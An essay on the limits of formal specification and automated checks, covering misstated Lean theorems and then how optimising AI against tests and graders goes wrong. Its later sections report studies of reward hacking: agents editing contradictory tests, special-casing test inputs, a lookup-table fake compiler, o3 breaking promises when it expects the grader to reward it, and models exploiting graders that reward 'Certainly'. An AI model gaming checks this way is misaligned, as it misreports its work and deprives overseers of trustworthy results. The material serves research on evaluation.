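The person who made the request can settle questions about its meaning that no automatic test can. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user about it. For the request to find shared elements, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. An answer of "no" rules out every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Like other methods based on disagreement, it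 misses a misreading that every candidate shares.

### Who checks the examples?

Testing a specification with examples moves part of the problem to the examples. Somebody has to decide that [1, 2, 2] is the right output for [2, 1, 2], and could get it wrong. People can usually judge a concrete output without consulting a further rule, so the checking doesn't go on forever. But it ends in human judgement instead of a proof, and that judgement covers only the cases somebody considered.

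Like a program, a specification can pass every example and still be wrong about some other input. It is still worth writing one, rather than only running the examples on the program, because a specification can cover cases its author never thought about. For example, someone who requires the output to contain "exactly the input's elements, each the same number of times" may have been thinking only of lost or invented numbers, but a verifier will also reject a function that drops repeats.

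People can also read a specification, which helps most when it is much shorter than the program. The two sorting conditions fit on one line, while a fast sorting routine may take hundreds. In VeriContest, however, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program 33, so reading the specification is not much quicker than reading the program.

McCarthy trusted a proof checker because many people use the same one. That reason rarely applies to specifications, because most are new and belong to one project. It does apply to shared specifications, such as the published standard for the zlib compression format. If that standard contained a serious mistake, some of the many programmers who rely on it would probably have noticed.

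### What makes a specification right?

In Turner's view, a specification has jurisdiction over the program. This treats the specification as a norm, which sets out how things ought to be, rather than a description, which sets out how they are. The two differ in what people correct when there is a mismatch. If a map doesn't match the streets, the cartographer changes the map, but if a new building doesn't match the approved plans, the builder has to change the building.

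A specification can itself be wrong, just as building plans can leave out a fire exit. For example, it may order names by character code when staff expect to find Émile near Emily. The program should meet the specification, and the specification should match what the people responsible want, which works as long as they want something definite.

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most software has no specification. Galois formally verifies systems for clients, and when its staff ask for a specification, they may receive two slides or a 7,000-page document. If they then find that the system violates the document, the client may reply that the point doesn't matter, or that its own team changed the behaviour six months ago. The client may also never have considered whether some unusual behaviour should be allowed.

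Galois's main example is the PDF document format. It has a published standard, but many real files break it. Users tend to blame the reader program when a file won't open, so developers make their readers repair faulty files, and each reader does this differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not classify most files as clearly good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification that, by its own account, neither described what existing readers do nor stated what anyone agreed they should do.

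Galois contrasts PDF with compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels, which have clear boundaries and widely agreed purposes. The best-known successes of formal verification are also systems of these three kinds, which suggests that people chose to verify systems with unusually clear specifications. The success of the CompCert compiler and the seL4 microkernel may therefore be a poor guide to what verification can do for a web browser or a payroll system.

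But the title overstates the case. People who disagree about how to repair a damaged PDF can still agree that opening it must not let an attacker take over the computer. That is a partial specification, and Galois accepts that partial specifications are useful. It also gives the Rust compiler's guarantee against memory errors as an example of a specification. People can sometimes create agreement where none exists. Developers of PDF readers could agree to reject every file that breaks the standard, which would make the standard an effective norm. They have not done so because their users would lose access to documents that open today. Whether to accept that loss depends on what people want, which Galois says even Claude can't tell us.

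### Can anyone certify that nothing is missing?

Krentsel and colleagues make a more general claim, that in an open and changing world nobody can certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. To certify the requirement gap closed, someone would have to show that the behaviours the requirements permit are exactly those that the responsible people would accept. One way would be to ask those people about every possible run of the program. Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why this fails:

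- People know more than they can state as rules. Few would think to write that a database must keep the values its clients give it.
- People change their minds when they see what a program does. A manager may realise that large refunds need approval only after an AI agent has paid one.
- A list of every relevant situation would amount to a complete model of the world, so the requirement gap cannot be closed this way unless the model gap is closed too.

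The alternative is to build a predictor of people's judgements. But a predictor that matches every past judgement may still be wrong about a new case, and Krentsel and colleagues regard reliably simulating human judgement as an unsolved problem.

Their argument about the model gap resembles Smith's. Reasoning inside a model cannot reveal what the model leaves out, and a more detailed model has the same limitation. Real-world testing does not rely on the model, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others do not exist yet.

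They allow an exception for bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Suppose people want only that it outputs (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs x and y, so that 255 + 1 gives 0. The requirements can state this exactly, and the model can include all 65,536 input pairs and the rules of Boolean logic, so both gaps close, but only for this property. Speed, power consumption and behaviour in extreme heat would each need further requirements and a larger model.

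The exception is narrower than it looks, because the adder example closes the gaps by stipulating what people want and how the circuit behaves. With a real chip, whether buyers care only about sums depends on the buyers, and whether the chip follows Boolean logic depends on physics. The example shows that the gaps can close for a mathematical object, but for a physical one, engineers can gather very strong evidence that the gaps are small.

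How much the general argument proves depends on what "certify" means. If it means proving something beyond all doubt, the conclusion is right, but it applies equally to bridges and aircraft, which people use with good reason. If it means having enough evidence for a particular purpose, the argument does not show that certification is impossible. How much evidence is enough depends on how often specifications turn out to be wrong and how much harm results, which are practical questions. Krentsel and colleagues accept part of this, since they recommend narrowing the gaps and matching the effort to the risk.

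A program's requirements rarely need to permit every acceptable behaviour, because the program is safe to use if they permit *only* acceptable ones. For example, a company that cannot say which large refunds its AI agent should pay can forbid any refund above $100. This rule blocks some refunds that managers would have approved, but nobody has to work out in advance which ones. Managers still have to identify which smaller refunds would be unacceptable.

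An AI could learn to predict what managers will approve, even though any finite set of past judgements is compatible with many rules. New employees learn this from a limited number of cases. The AI might then suggest requirements that nobody had thought to write. But prediction works only if the managers already have a view. If they have never considered whether a customer who died before receiving a refund is still owed one, the AI can raise the question, but someone with the authority to decide has to answer it.

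## Is the problem different for computer-checked mathematics?

The gaps closed for the 8-bit adder because it was a mathematical object, and pure mathematics deals only with such objects. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on assumptions about memory, sensors or users, so it has no model gap. A false theorem is unlikely to pass because a small kernel checks every step, as it does for program proofs. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement, or a definition it depends on, doesn't mean what readers think it does.

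### An easy version of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of the conjecture in Lean, using genuine primes and standard arithmetic, and proved that version.

The trick depends on how Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The result must also be a natural number, and 3 − 5 would be negative, so Lean defines it as 0. In general, a − b is 0 whenever b is at least as large as a.

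For an even number n of 6 or more, the intended claim is that there are odd primes p and q with p + q = n. In ordinary arithmetic, this is the same as (p + q) − n = 0. With Lean's natural numbers, however, the second equation means only that p + q is no larger than n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it every time:

| n | (3 + 3) − n in ordinary arithmetic | (3 + 3) − n in Lean's natural numbers |
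|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −14 | 0 |

All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem is true as written. More kernels would not help, since each would check the same statement. Trying out the primes exposes the fault immediately, because 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, which is 6.

Similar mistakes happen by accident. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that an AI assistant translated into Lean for a project on prime numbers. Dividing 3 by 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 1, so n^(3/2) became n^1. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, quickly proved the mistranslated inequality. Tao had not reviewed the translation carefully enough, because it passed Lean's type checker and looked right.

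Tao expects people to notice such errors when they try to use the faulty lemma (an intermediate result), as long as the final theorem is stated correctly. The kernel checks that the lemmas imply the final theorem, so a misstated lemma can waste time but can't make a false final theorem pass. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore read just the final statement and its definitions.

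### How often are formal statements wrong?

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. In 252 of these cases (87%), the source was clear, but the person or AI translating it made a mistake, such as leaving out a condition or overlooking how Lean subtracts. In the other 39, the source relied on an unstated convention or contained an error.

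An audit of 100 statements found 14 that were unfaithful. Only three weakened the intended claim and so risked a false acceptance. Four were impossible to prove as written, and seven changed the meaning slightly without making the problem easier. None of the 100 was an open conjecture, so the rate may differ for open conjectures.

An error in a definition is easy to miss, because the theorem that uses it can look normal. One example from the collection concerns groups, which are, roughly, systems of reversible operations. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of different results reachable in at most n steps never exceeds C × n^d for n ≥ 1. The faulty definition also required this for n = 0. Zero steps give one result, doing nothing, but C × 0^d is 0 unless d is 0. That forces d to be 0, so the number of results can never exceed C and only finite groups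 qualify. A deep theorem by Mikhail Gromov describes the structure of all groups with polynomial growth. Under the faulty definition, it would cover only finite groups, for which it is trivial.

The maintainers guard against such errors by proving simple facts about each new definition and running automatic provers on the whole collection. Most of the resulting proofs and disproofs they inspect turn out to involve misstated problems, so a quick proof of an open conjecture is a reason to check that the conjecture was stated correctly.

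### Erdős problems that were easier than intended

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved Problem 124, which concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to check the formal statement before people got excited.

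Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had proved something Erdős really asked, but it was the easier of two versions Erdős had posed. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one in two problem collections from 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem.

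The Lean statement also had an unintended extra condition, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Comparing the Lean code with the website would not have revealed the more important discrepancy, because the website gave the easier version too. Bloom recognised the discrepancy from the original papers.

In Problem 918, the error was one missing symbol. The problem concerns how many colours the points of an infinite network need so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It uses three sizes of infinity, ℵ₀ < ℵ₁ < ℵ₂. Erdős and András Hajnal asked in 1968 whether a network with ℵ₂ points could need ℵ₂ colours even though every part with ℵ₁ points needs *at most* ℵ₀. Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper, and a draft Lean version omitted it too.

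Without those words, every part must need exactly ℵ₀ colours. If a part may leave out lines, the answer is trivially no, because ℵ₁ points with no lines between them need only one colour. Commenters on the website noticed this. The Lean draft required each part to keep all the lines between its points, but AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version too.

Problem 728 also had faulty wording in its source. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), it was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. The first AI proof, announced on 4 January 2026, did not settle the problem because the website's wording was vague, and a new formal proof followed two days later.

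### What did Lean establish about Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had taken 88 hours to find a proof that it can. Writing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

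A month later Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that the Lean proof does not correspond to the 166-page prose proof. Their paper bears differently on three claims:

| Claim | What Bastounis and colleagues argue |
|---|---|
| The formal theorem holds | They accept this |
| The formal theorem states the advertised result | They present no evidence against it |
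| The prose argument is sound | They argue that the Lean proof does not show this, but do not claim that the argument is wrong |

There is good evidence that the theorem states the right result. OpenAI used a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection and, according to the collection, changed only technical details such as notation. The original statement was written before the proof existed, so nobody could have fitted it to the proof. In September, independent mathematicians were still reviewing whether the theorem matched the intended result.

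The official problem has four alternatives, and OpenAI claims two of them. As *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains, alternative (C) requires some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force for which every smooth solution with bounded energy breaks down. The abstract of OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a more specific result, in which the fluid starts from rest and reaches unbounded velocity. Alternative (C) alone doesn't establish either of those details.

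Many experts had wanted an answer to the Navier-Stokes problem for a fluid with no outside force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's result meets the official wording of the prize problem but does not answer it for that case. This is a requirement gap in the prize rules, and no Lean check could detect it.

### Why the Lean proof and the prose differ

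Bastounis and colleagues use a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, to show how a mismatch can arise between a proof and its Lean translation. They asked a chatbot to translate a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot produced a correct Lean proof instead of translating the wrong one. When a system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, nothing requires it to keep a mistake, or even to keep a correct argument if another one is easier to formalise.

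One of their examples from the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an operation, N⁻¹, that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. Let ‖F‖ᵣ be the largest size reached by a function F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions are:

- Prose: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative. But a reader can check the prose bound by hand. F is a sum of waves, each with a two-dimensional frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Undoing N multiplies each wave by at most about |k|, by an earlier bound in the paper, and differentiating m times multiplies it by about |k|^m. The result shrinks like |k|^−3, which is fast enough for the sum over all two-dimensional frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs, which doesn't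 matter here because F has infinitely many.

Another mismatch is harder to assess. To bound an effect of the fluid's pressure, the prose proof relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof needs only a simpler fact and reaches a different bound. Lean's acceptance of its version is no evidence that the prose version of the step is correct, so mathematicians still have to review the prose.

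### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful AI translation is "harder than any computational problem". They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials and, for one of them, p, defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and gives the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

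The algebra is easy, but r exists only if n does. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no number satisfies the definition. A Lean translation can still pass, because Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, which gives n = 0 and r = 1.

In their view, a faithful translator has to refuse when r is undefined, so it must decide whether n exists. They prove that no algorithm can always do this for polynomials with nine or more unknowns xᵢ, even with an imaginary device that solves Turing's halting problem. More complicated definitions lead to still harder problems, without limit.

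The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is right about every such text. It does not show that any particular statement is hard to translate, just as Turing's result doesn't stop people from proving that particular programs finish. The theorem also depends on requiring the translator to refuse. Someone can easily translate Bertrand Russell's sentence "the present King of France is bald" into German without knowing whether France has a king. Similarly, a translator could write "if n exists, then …", or mark the existence of n as something the author still has to prove. Either would keep the assumption visible, whereas Lean's default value hides it.

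A failed project by Meta is more worrying in practice. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the work of checking that the translations were faithful. Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined that book and could not find a single translated statement without a fatal error. A book's translation is faithful only if thousands of statements and definitions are right, so reading one final theorem is not enough to check it.

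No rebuttal to the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, accept its argument and distinguish two kinds of faithful translation. A *statement-faithful* translation establishes the author's claim, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a result is true. An *argument-faithful* translation also follows the author's reasoning, which an author needs in order to learn whether a written proof works. They recommend settling the exact claims before running any tool and having a person choose how to read any ambiguous claim.

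### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers at once. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, responded in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and does not claim to *know* they are true before studying them.

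Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but people also learn by being sceptical themselves. Someone who doubts that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice may try to picture three crossings, fail, and understand why. People do not get this experience from reading a certificate from Lean.

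Others think reading the statement is enough. In cod1r's discussion thread *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a Harmonic employee wrote that once a proof is in Lean, "there is no doubt that the proof is correct", as long as the statement is right. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, likewise treats the formal version of an AI-found proof, not the prose, as the guarantee of correctness.

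The second view is more convincing if the question is only whether a theorem is true. Mathematicians already rely on authority when they cite long proofs they have not read, and Lean is an unusually good authority because anyone can rerun the check. Friedman's objection is stronger as a point about understanding, which neither a certificate nor a short statement provides.

Even so, reading the statement can be hard. A reader who knows how Lean subtracts can check a Lean statement of Goldbach's conjecture in a minute. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Clay problem, is that two quantities attached to certain curves are equal. Buzzard pointed out in November 2025 that Lean's main mathematical library defined neither quantity. Someone would have to write both definitions before anyone could state the conjecture in Lean, and anyone relying on a proof would have to check the definitions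 or trust someone who had.

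## What happens to a check when an AI is optimised against it?

A sound proof checker's verdict is as reliable on an AI's ten-thousandth attempt as on its first. Test results are less reliable after many attempts, because some wrong programs pass and each attempt is another chance to produce one. Developers still use test results, with good reason, to choose among attempts, guide revisions and train models.

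### How a check trains a model

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the training method introduced earlier, uses an automatic check's verdicts in place of human ratings. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the most popular method, called GRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example eight.
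2. The check gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program works out each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The calculation uses only the verdicts, so training reinforces all passing attempts equally, whether or not they are correct.

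Optimising an AI against a check can produce large gains. In one experiment in the survey, training raised a small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 4.82% to 75.85%. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

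Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings limit what a model can learn, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They prefer "grounded" rewards, by which they mean signals from the environment, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, makes a broader prediction, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

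- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

AI's later successes with formal proofs fit this prediction well. But it is hard to tell whether a task meets the fourth condition. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, but a layperson can only see that photos load, not whether the site really erases a photo when a user deletes it. Wei also observes that people can optimise nearly anything they can measure. If a check measures something slightly different from what people want, training will optimise what the check measures. For example, an assistant rewarded for a student's exam results might teach only what the exam covers. Silver and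 Sutton partly anticipate this problem and suggest using user feedback to adjust which signals count.

A higher score after training does not always mean that the model learned from the check. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word when given the first 60% of each.

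### Retrying until something passes

The simplest way to use a check is to keep generating attempts until one passes. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, and all correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones pass the tests. By the earlier Bayes formula, a passing attempt has only about a 9% chance of being correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for what happens with N independent attempts. Let s be the probability that an attempt passes, and a the probability that it is right and passes. If the system submits one of the passing attempts at random, then

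P(the submitted answer is right) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the probability that anything passes at all, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the share of passes that are right, and N does not affect it. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109:

| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | Submitted answer is right | Submitted answer is wrong |
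|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.2% | 90.8% |

With 100 attempts, the model has probably found a right answer, but the tests can't distinguish it from about ten wrong ones that also pass.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument about language models when many researchers hoped that enough retries would let weak models match strong ones. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short functions, to select programs, then judged those programs with much larger test suites. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the larger suites. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

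The extra passes gained by retrying come mainly from hard tasks, where a pass is less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues give an example using figures measured for a small Llama model. Its programs were correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. At these rates, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, one that passes only on the second attempt 58%, and one that passes only on the third 42%. If installing a wrong program does as much harm as installing a correct one does good, the developer should give up after two failures, even if further attempts are free.

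Retrying works much better with a stricter check. Iyengar proves that wrong acceptances lower the probability of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass. If one in 10,000 wrong attempts passes, wrong acceptances over a hundred attempts lower the probability of success by at most one percentage point.

### Learning from error messages

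Iyengar's formula assumes blind resampling, in which the model learns nothing from its failures, so its hundredth attempt is no more likely than its first to pass the tests with wrong code. Coding agents usually search adaptively instead, using the error messages from failed tests. An agent whose sorting function failed on [2, 1, 2] can pass that test by fixing the fault or by adding a line that returns [1, 2, 2] for that one list. After enough messages, an agent could pass every test with a table of stored answers, so f depends on how long the agent has searched and how much each failure revealed, as well as on the tests.

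Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which an AI looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could revise its patches. Some of that increase would have come from the extra attempts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. Newer benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2, once without seeing the tests and once with them. The audit confirmed that the tests for 23 tasks accepted wrong work. These figures show how many tasks have a weakness that an AI can exploit, not how often agents do so when they are trying to do the task properly.

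Passing tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct once an agent has revised the program to pass them. If the agent always revises until the visible tests pass, f is 1 and the final pass is no evidence of correctness, even if the revisions fixed real bugs.

Tests withheld from the agent can still provide evidence. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used them to judge agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as two separate database commands. The withheld tests covered combinations of those features that the written specification also required, such as using both commands in one query.

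Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but scores on the withheld tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the withheld tests than on the visible ones with each of three search strategies. The largest gap in any run was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Further search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Instead of a real compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

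Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and withheld test scores as reward hacking, which is too broad. The withheld tests were harder than the visible ones, so an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that much of the gap came from ordinary incompetence. Researchers could isolate the effect of fitting to the visible tests by writing one pool of tests and randomly choosing which ones to withhold. Whatever the cause, a low score on the withheld tests still matters to a developer deciding whether to use the program.

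Withheld tests also lose value with repeated use. If an agent submits 20 wrong programs, and each independently has a 10% chance of passing the withheld tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Detailed feedback would speed up this loss. Withheld tests may also share the visible tests' assumptions. The key-value store that kept only seeds would have passed any number of withheld tests that computed their values by the same formula.

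### When the tests contradict the task

Researchers often can't tell whether an agent exploited its tests or made an honest mistake. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the written task. If the task said a function should return 2 for some input, for example, they changed one test to expect 3. In another version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. They told the agents to follow the written task, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any flaws they found. An agent could therefore pass only by violating its instructions.

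The researchers built these tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test suite that accepted either the developer's original fix or unchanged code. Among the 2025 models tested, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered test. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that recognised them or interfered with the comparison of results.

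The instructions made a large difference on short problems. With a looser prompt, GPT-5 passed 92% of the problems with contradictory tests, compared with 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. The loosest prompt also told models to "pass all tests", so some of those passes reflect conflicting instructions. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting it end the task and ask for human help reduced the rate to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

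Averaged over the models, letting agents submit several times raised their success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their violations on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests reduced violations to almost zero but also lowered success on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that success and prevented agents from editing them, though agents could still tailor code to particular test cases.

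The violation rates show that telling an agent to put the written task first often doesn't stop it from cheating when it can see that only the tests decide success. These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

### Does training teach a model to follow its grader?

A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to satisfy its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished between the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

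They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. The first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model followed the leadership, the second copy would break the promise more often. If it followed the grader, the first copy would.

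| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader far more closely. It broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the first set of documents changed little. The second set made it mostly honest. Its honesty apparently depended on whether it predicted that honesty would be rewarded.

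The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless matters of coding style in 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models increasingly followed the grader as training progressed, though the strength of this trend varied between tasks. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. These results come from one training run, and the o3 that OpenAI released had also received safety training. In a separate experiment, an ordinary version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

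A model that learns to exploit checks may also start to misbehave in other ways. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave in situations unlike those in training. One partial remedy, "inoculation prompting", is to explicitly permit the exploit in the training prompt, so that the model does not learn to treat exploiting a check as defying its developers. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

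If a model learns to produce whatever its grader rewards, adding more checks of the same kind may not reveal this. A model that correctly predicts what each check rewards will pass them all, so training has no failure to correct.

### Are false acceptances worse than false rejections?

When an AI retries blindly until an answer passes the check, false acceptances are more dangerous than false rejections, because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer, while a false rejection usually just leads to another attempt.

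Training is different if the errors are random, meaning that they do not depend on anything in the attempt except whether it is right. Suppose right attempts pass 70% of the time and wrong ones 10%. Subtracting the group's average removes the reward that both kinds of attempt share, and leaves a signal proportional to the difference:

J = P(pass given right) − P(pass given wrong) = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

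*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that right attempts gradually become more common if J is positive, and that wrong attempts take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the model learns nothing useful. In this theory, an extra percentage point of false rejections does as much harm as an extra point of false acceptances.

One check can therefore be better than another for training but worse for retrying. For example, suppose a lenient check accepts every right attempt and 10% of wrong ones, while a strict check accepts half of the right attempts and 1% of wrong ones. J is 0.9 for the lenient check and 0.49 for the strict one, so the lenient check gives the stronger training signal. But on a task that the model solves 1% of the time, only 9% of the attempts that pass the lenient check are right, compared with 34% of those that pass the strict one.

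Experiments partly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that the small model that reached 75.85% with correct rewards still reached 72.02% when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. Another model collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still positive. When two noisy checks both had a J of 0.3, the one with more false acceptances gave a slightly worse result, 14.6 against 16.0. A clean check gave 20.8.

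Real checks, however, usually make the same mistake every time, and a model can learn to trigger it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answers they knew. They added different errors to an otherwise perfect check and trained models against it.

When the check rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did almost as well as with a perfect check. When it accepted answers that were only close to correct, almost every attempt was earning a reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. The worst results came from some checks that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", a model put the word before mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6%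 with a perfect check. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A mistake that the check rarely makes at first can become common once training rewards outputs that trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe the same effect with a language model as the judge. The judge tended to accept certain stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:".

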